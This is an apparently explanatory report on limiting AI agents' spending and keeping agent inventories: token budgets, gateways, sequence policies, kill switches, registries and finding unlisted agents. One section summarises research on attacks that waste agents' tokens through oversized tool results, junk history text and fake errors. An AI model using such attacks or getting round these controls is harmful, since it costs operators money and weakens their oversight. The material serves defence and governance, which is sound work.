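For example, the invoice checker has $1 left and is about to send a prompt of 40,000 tokens, with the reply capped at 4,000. At $5 per million prompt tokens and $25 per million reply tokens, the prompt costs 20 cents and the reply at most 10, so the gateway reserves 30 cents. Other calls can use only the remaining 70. The reply turns out to have 1,000 tokens, so the gateway charges 22.5 cents and releases 7.5. If the agent had only 25 cents left, the gateway would refuse this call, even though the budget would have covered its actual cost. Some money therefore goes unused at the end of a budget, but the agent never exceeds it.

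*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a full system built on this principle to protect agents from attackers who try to waste their tokens. A program outside the agent divides each task into fixed subtasks and gives each one a one-time token budget. The agent can plan as it likes within a subtask, but it gets no new budget by retrying, restarting or changing its name. The program decides whether a subtask is complete by checking business records, such as the status of an order, and ignores the agent's claim.

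All model and tool calls go through a gateway, which reserves tokens before a model call and settles the reservation afterwards. It then checks the result before passing it to the agent. If the gateway can't determine whether a call went through, it keeps the tokens reserved and doesn't blindly repeat the call.

The budgets come from past runs without attacks. For each completed subtask, Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest budget that would have let every call through:

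budget needed = the largest value, over all calls, of (tokens used before the call + tokens reserved for the call).

Say a subtask made two calls. The first reserved 25,000 tokens and used 12,000, and the second reserved 30,000 and used 15,000. The subtask used 27,000 tokens, but it needed a budget of 42,000 (12,000 + 30,000), because otherwise the gateway would have refused the second call.

They then take the most demanding subtask in each task and find the 95th percentile across tasks. They correct this figure for errors on tasks left out of the estimate and add a 2% margin. Using the most demanding subtask matters because if each task had ten subtasks, and each subtask independently had a 5% chance of exceeding its budget, 40% of tasks would stop before finishing.

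When a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, it can draw on a recovery pool, which holds 10% of the run's tokens. All subtasks share the pool, nothing refills it, and a run gets at most three recovery attempts.

Chen and colleagues compared the system with an agent that had the same subtasks but no token budgets, using 127 customer-service and similar tasks. Without attacks, the limits did little harm. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both versions completed 76% of tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the version with budgets completed 86% and the version without them completed 83%, a difference of about four tasks.

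These are the Qwen results with each attack at its strongest:

| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | With budgets | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huge tool results | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Junk text that stays in the agent's history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| False timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

Errors are a common cause of runaways, but the 5% saving on false errors doesn't show how much the budgets would save in a real endless loop. The researchers injected at most four errors per task, and after that the tool worked again, so the unlimited agent never faced an error that wouldn't go away.

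Across all levels of the three attacks, the agent completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery pool and 21% to 31% without it. It used less than 40% of the pool. A budget that simply ends the task can therefore help an attacker make tasks fail, while a small, fixed reserve lets the agent finish many of them.

The design has two demanding requirements. The agent must be unable to bypass the gateway, and someone must define the subtasks and a test of completion in advance. The design therefore suits tasks such as refunds and invoices better than open-ended research.

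### Judging a sequence of actions

A budget only adds up costs, so it can't separate useful spending from waste until the money is spent. Kaptein and colleagues propose checking each action, before the agent takes it, against everything the agent has done so far. In their framework, a policy takes the agent's identity, its steps so far, the proposed next step and any relevant facts about other agents, and returns the probability of a violation. Their main examples concern data. Reading a confidential database and sending an email may each be acceptable, but sending an external email right after reading the database may not be.

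The same approach can catch runaway agents. A rule could stop the invoice checker when it looks up the same supplier for the tenth time without getting any new information, even though each lookup is allowed on its own. The system can update a few counters at each step instead of rereading the whole history. Chen and colleagues' gateway has rules of this kind for identical calls, repeated errors and a lack of verified progress.

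One of the example policies is a step limit whose score rises steadily. With a maximum of 400 steps, it gives 0.75 at step 300, and the company might have the agent pause at that score and block it at 1. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores from several policies as

combined score = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If ten policies each give an action a risk score of 0.1, the combined score is 0.65, so the system might block an action that no single policy scores as risky. One recommendation is to run a new policy for a while in a mode that only records what it would have done.

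The paper reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work at Kyvvu, which is building a system of this kind. At least one large provider, AWS, now offers something similar. TheNote's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* summarises the AWS announcement of AgentCore policies that apply to sequences of actions.

### What the system can do when an agent reaches its limit

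| Response | What happens | Where it fits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The next call fails, but the agent keeps running | A cap on one tool or key | The agent may keep retrying |
| Pause and ask | The system saves the agent's state and a person decides | Expensive work that may be worth finishing | Nobody may answer until morning |
| Slow down | Calls have to wait | A surge that may be legitimate | The total keeps growing |
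| Save and stop | The agent finishes the current item, records its progress and ends | Scheduled jobs such as the invoice checker | It needs some budget in reserve |
| Kill | The system ends the agent at once and blocks its credentials | A suspected attack, or harm that grows by the second | It may leave a change half made |

When a call is refused because of a spending limit, the program running the agent may keep retrying it. After a customer passes one of Anthropic's monthly caps, all requests, including automatic retries, fail until the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit. The failed requests use no tokens, but the agent's machine and its other paid tools still cost money. The program therefore has to distinguish a spending refusal from a temporary overload and end the run. Anthropic's gateway marks its refusals as ones that a program shouldn't retry.

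Anthropic also sets "ramp limits", which let an organisation's use of a model grow only a step at a time above its recent peak. This gives people more time to notice a surge, but a runaway at half speed still costs $25 an hour for as long as it lasts, so the organisation also needs a cap on total spending.

Pausing works best if the person who decides can see what the agent has done and what it still has to do. Anthropic gives administrators of its business plan a queue of requests for higher limits, with information to help them decide. But Kaptein and colleagues warn that a large fleet can produce more requests than people can read. Approvals may then become automatic.

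Delta Air Lines built a kill switch into its gateway. The switch can block traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026). Blocking traffic wouldn't end background scripts or delete rented machines, so a complete shutdown has to do both as well.

### Stopping in the middle of a change

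The invoice checker only reads records, so stopping it at any moment does little harm. But suppose the company also lets it pay invoices. For each one, it sends the payment and then marks the invoice as paid. If it reaches its $20 limit between these two steps, the supplier has the money but the invoice still looks unpaid. The agent may then pay it again the next night, which could lose the company thousands of dollars.

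Conventional ways of ending a program don't take this into account. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* observes that operating systems treat termination as an event, "never a decision to be weighed".

A checkpoint, a saved record of progress, lets an agent resume safely. Before each payment, the program records the invoice and a unique payment reference. After an interruption, it checks that reference with the bank. Under the recovery rules in *Bounded Autonomy*, the agent doesn't repeat a payment that went through, may retry one that didn't, and must not retry if nobody can establish what happened.

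Checkpoints also reduce the work lost when an agent is killed. If the agent checks 200 invoices a night at 10 cents each and saves nothing until the end, killing it at a random moment wastes $10 on average. If it saves its results after every ten invoices, killing it wastes about 50 cents.

A warning threshold gives the agent time to reach a safe point. The company can set it at

warning threshold = cap − most it can cost to finish one item − most it can cost to save and report.

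If the cap is $20, finishing an invoice costs up to $1.50 and writing the morning's list costs up to 50 cents, so the program stops giving the agent new invoices once it has spent $18. Claude Code shows developers warnings at 75% and 95% of their cap, but nobody is there to read them at 2 a.m., so the program has to act on the warning. The hard limit stays at $20 in case the program fails to do so.

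### Choosing the number from past use

To choose a cap, the company needs a record of what the agent normally spends. In an invented record of 200 normal nights, the invoice checker spends a median of $6 a night and a maximum of $27. A false stop is a night when the cap would have interrupted legitimate work.

| Nightly cap | Nights above the cap | False stops a year for one agent | False stops a night for 1,000 similar agents | Most that 1,000 agents can spend in a night |
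|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 20 (10%) | 37 | 100 | $10,000 |
| $13 | 10 (5%) | 18 | 50 | $13,000 |
| $20 | 2 (1%) | 4 | 10 | $20,000 |
| $40 | 0 | None expected | None expected | $40,000 |

The zeros in the last row are based on 200 nights, so the true rate of false stops could still be as high as about 1.5% (95% confidence), or about 15 a night across the 1,000 agents.

A tight spending cap on a single agent costs more than it saves. Raising the cap from $10 to $20 prevents about 33 false stops a year, which saves about $495 if each stop takes 15 minutes of somebody's time at $60 an hour. The higher cap also adds $10 to the cost of each runaway, but at the earlier rate of one runaway per 1,000 agents a month, that adds only 12 cents per agent a year. A better reason for a lower cap is that a fault could affect every agent at once, but a cap on the fleet's total spending limits that loss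 at lower cost.

The record used to set the cap should leave out known runaways, because including them could make the cap high enough to allow another. If an earlier cap stopped the agent at $10 one night, the agent needed at least $10 that night, and perhaps much more. A company that treats $10 as the full cost of such nights and recalculates the cap from them will never find a reason to raise it. Chen and colleagues avoid this by treating the cost of an interrupted run only as a lower bound.

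Legitimate use can be far higher than in these examples. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. If that spending were spread evenly over 24 hours, a $100 daily cap would stop that researcher after one hour. At 21 working days a month, Anthropic's $200,000 monthly cap would cover about four such researchers. A single cap for everyone would either constantly interrupt the researchers or let the invoice checker spend 120 times its $20.

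High normal use also makes runaway agents harder to spot. An agent that wastes $50 an hour adds $1,200 a day, which is well within what such a researcher spends on a busy day. A cap on the researcher's total might never catch it, but a cap on each agent or task could.

Errors in enforcement can stop an agent that hasn't reached its limit. In a September 2026 post on Google's forum, *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000*, a user reported that Gemini requests had failed for about 15 hours, although the account page showed only ¥9,089 of spending against the ¥20,000 cap. A company whose agents must keep running needs a person who can check for such errors and lift a cap quickly.

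### Exceptions that expire

Even a well-chosen cap will sometimes be too low. At the end of the financial year, the accountant might ask for $60 a night. The exception should be logged with the approver's name, the reason and an end date, such as 7 January, after which the cap automatically returns to $20. If the agent needs $60 again in February, the accountant can cite the December runs as evidence that perhaps the normal cap should be raised.

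Exceptions without an end date accumulate. If 1% of 1,000 agents get a permanent increase each month, about 11% will have one after a year. Existing products may not end exceptions promptly or automatically. When an administrator lifts a Google Cloud spending cap that has taken effect, the cap won't stop the service again that month unless someone sets a higher amount. Lifting it on the 3rd for one urgent job, without also raising the amount, could leave the project uncapped for four weeks. In Anthropic's gateway, a higher cap for one person stays until somebody replaces or deletes it, so the company using the gateway has to schedule the change itself.

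## What does an agent inventory record, and how is it kept up to date?

An agent inventory should identify each agent and who is responsible for it, because an administrator needs both facts to raise an agent's cap or stop it. The company first has to decide what one entry stands for.

### What counts as one agent

Suppose the manufacturer has 12 factories, and each runs its own copy of the invoice checker with its own mailbox and keys. The company then has one design and 12 deployments. Each deployment runs once a night, which makes 4,380 runs a year, and if every run starts three sub-agents, the sub-agents add 13,140. The company could report one agent, 12, or more than 17,000, depending on whether it counts designs, deployments, or runs and sub-agents.

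| What the company lists | Entries | Question it answers | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | Which agents share these instructions? | Correct a faulty retry rule once, for all factories |
| Deployment | 12 | Who owns this agent, and what can it reach and spend? | Stop the copy in one factory |
| Run | 4,380 a year, plus sub-agents | What happened on Tuesday night, and what did it cost? | Find the run that made an expensive lookup |

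An agent inventory is most useful when it has one entry per deployment, because the same design can have a different owner, credentials and spending cap in each factory. Each entry can name the deployment's design, and a log can record runs under the deployment's identifier. Updating to a new version then means changing one field, unless the old and new versions run side by side with separate credentials, in which case each needs its own entry.

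A sub-agent that works for a few minutes with its parent's budget and credentials can be recorded in the log alone. It needs an inventory entry if it gets its own credentials or keeps running after its parent stops.

Microsoft's identity service for agents, Entra Agent ID, separates designs from deployments. A design is called a blueprint, and each agent created from it gets its own identity. According to Microsoft, an agent identity has an identifier and a display name but no credentials, so it relies on the blueprint's. Semperis, a security company, says that disabling a blueprint also disables every identity created from it. That would help if all 12 invoice checkers had the same fault. But a thief who stole the blueprint's credential could presumably act as any of the 12.

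Published totals depend on what the publisher counts. Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026) reports Microsoft's announcement that Agent 365, its inventory product, holds more than 50 million agents. Microsoft counts agents built by Microsoft and by outside companies in each customer's total, and it can show unpublished drafts only from Copilot Studio, its low-code tool. If the 50 million was counted the same way, it includes many agents that no customer built and omits some drafts that customers built with other tools.

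### An entry for the invoice checker

The table gives a possible entry for one factory's copy, with made-up values.

| Field | Entry | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | invoice-checker-07, plus an ID that never changes | Which agent to block when this ID appears in a log or on a bill |
| Owner | The accountant, with the IT service desk as technical contact | Whom to call tonight, and who can say whether the agent should continue |
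| Purpose | Compare new invoices with purchase orders and list discrepancies | Whether an odd action is part of its job, and whether other software now does that job |
| Model | Provider, model version and template version | Whether a faulty update affects this agent |
| Tools | Reads the invoice mailbox and purchase orders, queries the supplier lookup | Which systems to check for damage |
| Credentials | The names of its account, model key and lookup key, and where the company stores them | What to revoke |
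| Limits | $20, 3 million tokens and 3 sub-agents a night; 2 hours and 400 steps a run; 1 run at a time | Whether to wake someone or wait until morning |
| Parent | None; the company scheduler starts it | What else to stop so that it doesn't start again |
| Last activity | Ran last night; somebody last opened its list 14 months ago | Whether to suspend it |
| Expiry | 31 December | When to ask the owner for a renewal |

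The credentials field should never contain the keys themselves, or anyone who could read the inventory could use them.

The limits field should also state where the company enforces each limit, since a cap in a prompt isn't a hard limit. It's safest to copy the number automatically from the system that enforces it. If someone raises the cap from $20 to $60 in the gateway and forgets to update the inventory, an administrator would underestimate the possible loss by $40 a night.

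The person named in the owner field may not be able to both judge whether the agent is still needed and revoke its access. The accountant knows whether anyone still needs the list of discrepancies, but probably can't revoke a key. Microsoft splits these jobs between an owner, who looks after the technical side, and a sponsor, who is accountable for the agent. Each agent identity must have at least one sponsor, but owners are optional.

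An inventory needs two dates for an agent's last activity, the date it last ran and the date somebody last used its results, because a scheduled agent can keep running when nobody uses its output. The invoice checker has run every night for eighteen months, so only the second date shows that the company may no longer need it.

### From creation to closure

If people have to write entries by hand, they'll forget some, so the system that provisions an agent should also write its entry. Microsoft does this for Copilot Studio, where a new agent gets an Entra identity and appears in the registry within seconds. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that customers can't opt out of the identity. When the creator renames the agent or connects it to another system, Microsoft updates the entry automatically.

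Automatic updates work for facts the platform can observe. But an agent's purpose can go out of date without anyone editing the agent, as happened when the company bought software that checked invoices.

The next change comes when the owner leaves the company or changes jobs. Microsoft says customers can set up a workflow that automatically transfers sponsorship in either case. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Entra pushes passkeys, tightens identity security* (2026) lists automatic transfer among the features that were generally available by June. A workflow that covered only departures would not have run for the accountant, who never left the company.

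A transfer fills in the sponsor's name, but the new sponsor may not know what the agent does. The company could give them 30 days to confirm the agent's purpose, and suspend it if they don't. Microsoft has a preview feature for such periodic reconfirmation, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

An agent that has been idle for a long time should be suspended rather than deleted, in case somebody still needs it. Bradley (2026), in *Microsoft offers free clean-up for inactive Agent IDs*, describes a policy that notifies an agent's owners and sponsors after 60 days without activity, disables its identity after 90 days and deletes it after 455. An administrator has to switch the policy on and can exclude particular agents, but can't change the times.

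Those times don't suit agents that run once a year. Suppose an agent prepares tax forms and last ran on 31 January. The policy sends a notice on 1 April and disables the agent on 1 May. The next January the agent can't run, although it can still be recovered for about three months. A sponsor can't re-enable it, so if it has no owner, an administrator has to. Bradley recommends reviewing seasonal agents before switching the policy on. Microsoft doesn't recommend using the feature in production while it is in preview, but Bradley would turn it on anyway.

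The policy wouldn't catch the invoice checker at all, since an agent that runs every night is never inactive. The expiry date would.

Before closing an agent's entry, the company should take the agent off the scheduler, stop any processes and delete any machines it started, and revoke all its credentials. It should then mark the entry closed rather than erase it, because a bill for the agent's lookups might arrive a month later, and someone will need to know whose agent it was.

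### How agents become abandoned

An abandoned agent is one that nobody needs or looks after but that can still run or still has working credentials. The invoice checker became abandoned because nobody started shutting it down. Other agents become abandoned when somebody starts shutting them down but doesn't finish.

Rencore, which sells governance software, checks for agents that it calls "half-decommissioned". Some Microsoft agents have both an identity and a user account, with a mailbox and a presence in Teams. If an administrator disables only the user account, the agent disappears from view but can still get access tokens, the temporary passes that other systems accept. It can then keep using any permissions it has as an application.

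Deleting an agent's record can also leave the agent running but unlisted. Kortix's copy of instructions for Google's command-line tool gives two ways to remove an agent from Google's Agent Registry. If Google registered the agent automatically, the administrator deletes the running agent. If somebody registered it by hand, the administrator deletes the record, which presumably doesn't stop the agent.

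Credentials from other companies are also easy to miss. When somebody deletes a Copilot Studio agent, Microsoft removes the agent's registry entry and Entra identity. If the agent had a key for an outside lookup service, the key would keep working until somebody revoked it with that service.

Abandoned agents accumulate even if such mistakes are rare. If a company retires 1,000 agents a year and fails to complete 3% of the closures, it has 90 abandoned agents after three years. Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits to Put Copilot* (2026) reports that the account, mailbox and storage for an agent in Autopilot, a new Microsoft product, cost $1 a month before the agent does any work. At that price, 90 idle agents would cost $1,080 a year, which may be too little for anyone to notice. The greater risk is that somebody finds and uses an abandoned agent's credentials.

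The company's system can try each of an agent's credentials and mark the agent's inventory entry closed only when every service refuses them.

### A passive list or a registry that agents depend on

An administrator can read a passive list, but other systems don't check it, so an invoice-checking agent marked "retired" on the list still runs. With a registry, other systems check an agent's entry before they let the agent act.

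For example, an invoice-checking agent might ask the company's identity service for an access token. The service looks up the agent's inventory entry and, if the agent is active, hasn't expired and has limits, issues a token that lasts an hour. The gateways for models and tools accept only calls that carry a valid token, so an agent whose entry is missing or closed can't make those calls. This also helps keep the inventory accurate, because the owner of an agent with a missing entry will soon complain.

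Microsoft offers part of this. Its *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an administrator can disable one agent or one blueprint, or apply a policy that blocks tokens more widely. But according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, policies aimed at agent identities don't apply when an agent acts on behalf of a signed-in user, because Microsoft then checks the user instead.

Agents cannot renew their tokens while the registry is down, so any agent whose token expires during the outage stops. If 1,000 running agents renew at evenly spread times, a 20-minute outage stops about 333 of them with one-hour tokens, but only about 14 with 24-hour tokens. However, a token that has already been issued may keep working after an administrator disables the agent. A runaway agent that spends $50 an hour could then spend another $1,200 with a 24-hour token, compared with $50 with a one-hour token.

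Longer-lived tokens don't help with a very long outage either. Observer reports that an outage of roughly 24 hours disrupted Outlook, Exchange and Copilot in November 2026. A better compromise is to keep tokens short-lived and, during an outage, renew them for agents that a recent copy of the registry lists as active. The service would refuse new agents and higher limits until the registry returned. The gateway would keep its own list of blocked agents and continue to enforce spending caps, so some controls would still work during an outage.

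A registry with wrong entries may stop an agent that the company needs or allow a retired one to run. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 entries have the wrong status. In a passive list, those errors could go unnoticed for years. If a registry lists a needed agent as retired, the agent stops within an hour, which is disruptive but gets the entry corrected. Nobody complains when a registry lists a retired agent as active, so the company still has to review active entries.

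A mistake about a blueprint, or agent design, can affect more agents than a mistake about a single agent. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, if an administrator disables a blueprint that several organisations share, and chooses to disable it in all of them, agents in the other organisations can fail too.

### What current registries do

| Product | Agents it lists automatically | What someone must add or connect | Limits among the fields its maker describes? |
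|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent 365 | Those from Copilot Studio and Foundry | Other companies' platforms, and some blueprints | No; Microsoft keeps them on other pages |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Those that get an Entra identity at creation, such as new Copilot Studio agents | Identities for agents built elsewhere | No |
| AWS Agent Registry (2026 preview) | None in the usual workflow | A record for each agent | No, but customers can add custom fields |
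| Google Cloud Agent Registry | Google's own agents, and those on supported Google Cloud services | Agents that run elsewhere | Not in the examples Google gives |

Agent 365 is Microsoft's full inventory of agents, while Entra Agent ID manages their identities. Microsoft says an agent without an Entra identity appears only in Agent 365. In March 2026, TechTarget's *Microsoft 365 E7 adds AI governance; prices draw critiques* quoted Gartner's complaint that older agents couldn't get an identity unless someone recreated them. In September, Microsoft began migrating older Copilot Studio agents automatically.

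Agents from Foundry, Microsoft's platform for developers, also appear in Agent 365 as soon as somebody creates them, according to Microsoft. But Microsoft tells customers to register each blueprint in Agent 365 after creating it, and warns that some older blueprints may be missing. Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026) reports that from 4 November Microsoft would begin to let any ordinary user create blueprints, unless an administrator turned the setting off. Previously, only administrators and people with a special developer role could create them.

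To add agents on Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce or Databricks to the registry in Microsoft's Agent 365, an administrator connects the platform and copies over its list of agents. In the preview that Microsoft documented in June 2026, the administrator started each copy by hand, though Microsoft planned to add scheduling. If the administrator copies the list once a week, an agent that exists for three days has a 43% chance of appearing in the registry. The connection also needs powerful credentials. For Bedrock and Vertex AI, these include permission to delete agents, so the company has to protect the registry at least as well as the agents in it.

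The registry fields that Microsoft lists for a Copilot Studio agent include its creator, its connections to other systems and its status, but no cap on money, tokens or time. Administrators can set a monthly limit for each agent in the Power Platform admin center. Topedia Blog's *New Cost Management policies for Microsoft 365 Copilot finally offer spending limits* (2026) describes another page with monthly caps for the whole organisation, a service or a group of users. An administrator who finds a runaway agent in the registry therefore has to look elsewhere to learn how much more it can spend.

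Microsoft is previewing a feature in Agent 365, called Business Analytics, that compares an agent's cost with an estimate of the work it did, according to Observer. This could help a reviewer decide whether to keep the invoice checker.

AWS built its registry mainly as a catalogue, which it says helps developers find existing agents and tools so that teams don't build the same thing twice. InfoQ's *AWS Launches Agent Registry in Preview to Govern AI Agent Sprawl* (2026) reports that it can list agents wherever they run, including on other clouds and a company's own machines. But someone has to publish each record. Techzine's *AWS launches Agent Registry for managing AI agents* explains that they can enter the details by hand or give the address of a compatible agent or tool, and the registry will fetch the details from there.

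A curator then approves or rejects the record. Approval determines whether other people can find the agent in the catalogue, not whether the agent may run. A company could record the invoice checker's $20 cap in a custom field, but this would not limit the agent unless another system read and enforced the cap.

Google Cloud's *Register agents* says that Google automatically registers agents on supported Google Cloud services, and that its built-in agents need no configuration. Someone has to add the record for agents that run elsewhere.

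Google's registry can automatically record more about an agent if the agent uses Agent2Agent, an open standard with which agents publish a description of their identity and skills. Google Cloud's *Use automatic registration for agents* explains that the registry still lists agents that don't use the standard, but can't automatically capture details such as their address, identity or skills. An administrator would know that such an agent exists, but might not be able to match it to a suspicious call in a log until somebody added the missing details.

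## How are agents missing from the inventory found and brought under limits?

A provisioning system that writes its own inventory entries can list only the agents it creates. To find the others, a company has to look for the traces they leave, such as keys, bills and permissions. It then has to decide what to do with each agent it finds.

### How agents escape the inventory

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals about unlisted agents. They most often said that these agents arise in internal scripts and automation (51%) or on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%), followed by purchased software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows built by developers (40%).

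A script can become an agent gradually. For example, a scheduled script might copy invoices into a folder for years before someone adds a model call to sort them, and later a loop that lets the model look up missing details. The script might then be missing from the inventory because no one thought of it as a new agent to list.

Older IT records are little help in finding unlisted agents. David Baum, the governance vendor quoted earlier, told TechTarget that agents have no IP addresses, so they don't show up in an infrastructure inventory as servers do. Agents aren't users either. If the invoice checker used the accountant's login, the identity system would show the accountant's permissions, but not that a program was using them 200 times an hour.

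An employee can build an agent on a personal account without any help from the company. APRA (2026), which regulates Australia's banks and insurers, reviewed a group of large financial firms in late 2025 and found staff using AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases the firms relied on written policies or after-the-fact checks and had no technical restrictions to prevent this use.

Several agents that share a key can look like one agent. Agents inside purchased software and long-lived sub-agents can be missing from the inventory because the company's provisioning system may never handle them. Baum adds that some software vendors let customers observe the built-in agents only after an upgrade.

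### Why unlisted agents probably lack limits

If a company sets limits during provisioning, an agent that never goes through provisioning doesn't get them. Unlisted agents should therefore lack limits more often than listed ones, but this is an inference with little direct evidence. Improvado's uncapped key, which 161 scripts shared, fits the inference but is only one case.

Some unlisted agents still have limits. An agent in a low-code tool may get the tool's default step limit. One that runs on an employee's fixed-price subscription may stop when it uses up the monthly allowance, which limits the cost quite well even though the company has no control over it.

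People probably notice unlisted agents late, though this is an inference from the fact that an alert needs a recipient and an unlisted agent often has none. The Cloud Security Alliance found that only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, but its announcement has no figure for how long unlisted agents ran before anyone found them.

Stopping an agent may take longer still. In *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) by ISACA, an association of auditors and security staff, 56% of respondents didn't know how long their organisation would need to halt an AI system after a security incident. Among 681 European respondents, 21% could do it within half an hour (ISACA, 2026). The earlier runaway, at $50 an hour, would cost $25 in half an hour but $36,000 if nobody noticed it for 30 days, so faster discovery would save far more than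 a faster shutdown.

### What surveys say about inventories

Companies that sell governance products paid for most of the surveys on this subject. The most quoted figure comes from IBM Institute for Business Value's *AI in motion* (2026). SAP LeanIX (2026), which sells software for cataloguing a company's IT systems, surveyed its own customers. AvePoint, a data-governance vendor, commissioned Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026).

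| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Result | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Institute for Business Value | 1,006 senior executives in 20 countries, late 2025 to early 2026 | Whether the organisation keeps a complete, current AI inventory | 18% do | IBM, with the Dubai Future Foundation |
| SAP LeanIX | 228 enterprise architects and IT decision-makers, March 2026 | Visibility, even if partial, into agents in use or AI features in existing software | 49% have it | SAP LeanIX |
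| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Whether the organisation found previously unknown agents in the past year | 82% did | Token Security, which sells agent discovery |
| Osterman Research | 750 respondents in three world regions, published June 2026 | Whether the organisation can account for unsanctioned agent activity | 21.1% can't | AvePoint |

IBM's 18% figure covers AI assets in general, including models, assistants and workflows. The same survey found that only 27% of organisations knew where their AI was in use. An explanatory page by IBM later described the 18% as organisations with a complete inventory of their "AI agents". The survey figure can't support that description, because a company could have a good list of its agents and no list of its models, or the reverse.

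SAP LeanIX's 49% includes people with only partial visibility into an inventory of agents, so the share with a complete inventory is probably much lower. SAP leaves out the word "partial" when it reports that less than half have this visibility. The sample may also have raised the figure, because every respondent worked for a customer of a company that sells IT catalogues, and SAP LeanIX left people out of a chart if they couldn't or wouldn't answer.

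In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 82% of respondents had found unknown agents in the past year, and 68% had high confidence in their visibility. At least half of respondents must have given both answers. A company that searches thoroughly will find unknown agents and may then have good reason for confidence, so the two answers can be consistent, though the alliance treats them as a contradiction. The survey result also doesn't support the announcement's headline that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents now, since it only covers agents found in the past year.

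Osterman Research reports that the share of organisations that can't tell whether employees use unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026. Organisations may have become less able to detect this use, or more honest about how little they could detect before.

A company that has never searched for unlisted agents could have 100 of them and still sincerely report a complete inventory, so surveys like these probably overstate how complete inventories are. But the surveys' sponsors benefit if the problem looks large, and they can choose questions that make it look that way. There is no good way to tell which bias is stronger.

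Government audits are more independent, although the available ones concern AI systems in general. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), auditors asked 70 government organisations about their AI. The organisations reported 433 systems, but only 5%, or about 22, appeared in the public Algorithm Register. The organisations could name the rest when auditors asked, so the low share doesn't mean they had lost track of them. But 88% of the organisations used no more than three systems, so even a short list isn't published automatically. Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisicos Nederland* (2025) reports that the Dutch cabinet still considered registration insufficient in August 2025.

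GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, checked 20 agencies' lists of AI uses for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two lists included uses that weren't AI. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the Small Business Administration missed its legally required inventories from 2021 through 2024 and published its first, with seven entries, in March 2026.

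### Where to look, and what each source misses

| Source | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Issued credentials | Keys and accounts the company created, and when someone last used them | Personal keys, and agents that share a key or use a person's login |
| Model bills | Spending by key or project | Personal cards, models that run on a laptop, and AI included in a software subscription |
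| Network traffic | Devices that connect to model providers | Agents on a vendor's servers or an employee's home network |
| Code | Programs that call a model in a loop | Low-code agents, purchased software, and code that never leaves a laptop |
| Deployment records | Scheduled jobs and running services | Laptops, vendors' servers, and agents inside a job with an uninformative name |
| Software permissions | Programs with access to mailboxes, files or customer records | Agents that need no company data, or that use a person's login |

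The invoice checker has its own account and model key, so it appears in the credential list. It also appears on the bill, but a few dollars a night is easy to overlook. The scheduler lists a 2 a.m. job, and the mail system lists a program with permission to read the invoice mailbox. A code search finds nothing, because the accountant built the agent in a low-code tool. If the tool runs on its vendor's servers, the company's network carries no traffic to the model provider either.

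If the accountant had used a personal key and the vendor's own scheduler, the mailbox permission would be the only trace left. Software permissions are therefore a good place to start looking for agents that employees pay for themselves.

Encryption has made network traffic less informative, but not useless. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites research that used patterns in encrypted traffic to identify the topic of a prompt or which agent was running. It also notes that Encrypted Client Hello, which hides the name of the site a device is contacting, reduces what network monitoring can detect. Even when traffic is clearly visible, it may be hard to tell an agent from an employee chatting with the same model.

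Security software on employees' computers can find some of the agents missing from the inventory. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, some products now look for named local agents and report them. A product that works from a list of names would presumably miss an agent that an employee wrote from scratch.

The results of a single search also go out of date. If employees create 20 unlisted agents a week and the company searches once a quarter, about 260 can accumulate between searches. IBM recommends continuous discovery for this reason.

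### Disagreements between the sources

Most candidates that a search finds will already be in the inventory or won't matter. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that candidates are easy to find but hard to reconcile, because the code, the deployment records and the credentials each give a different list. They think the useful output is the set of agents that appear in one source but not in another, since ungoverned agents are found there.

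Different mismatches call for different responses. Oswal and Cadeddu consider an agent harmless if it exists in code but nobody has deployed it. They worry much more about a running program that holds a credential but matches no known code. The table lists other combinations.

| Mismatch | Likely explanation | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A key is in use, but the inventory has no entry for it | An unlisted agent, or a thief with a stolen key | Ask whoever created the key |
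| A program reads a mailbox, but the company pays for no model calls by it | An agent inside purchased software, or one on a personal key | Ask whoever granted the permission |
| The inventory lists an active agent, but no source shows any activity | A retired agent, or one that has moved to another key | Ask the owner |
| Code for an agent exists, but nothing runs it | An abandoned experiment | Leave it until someone deploys it |

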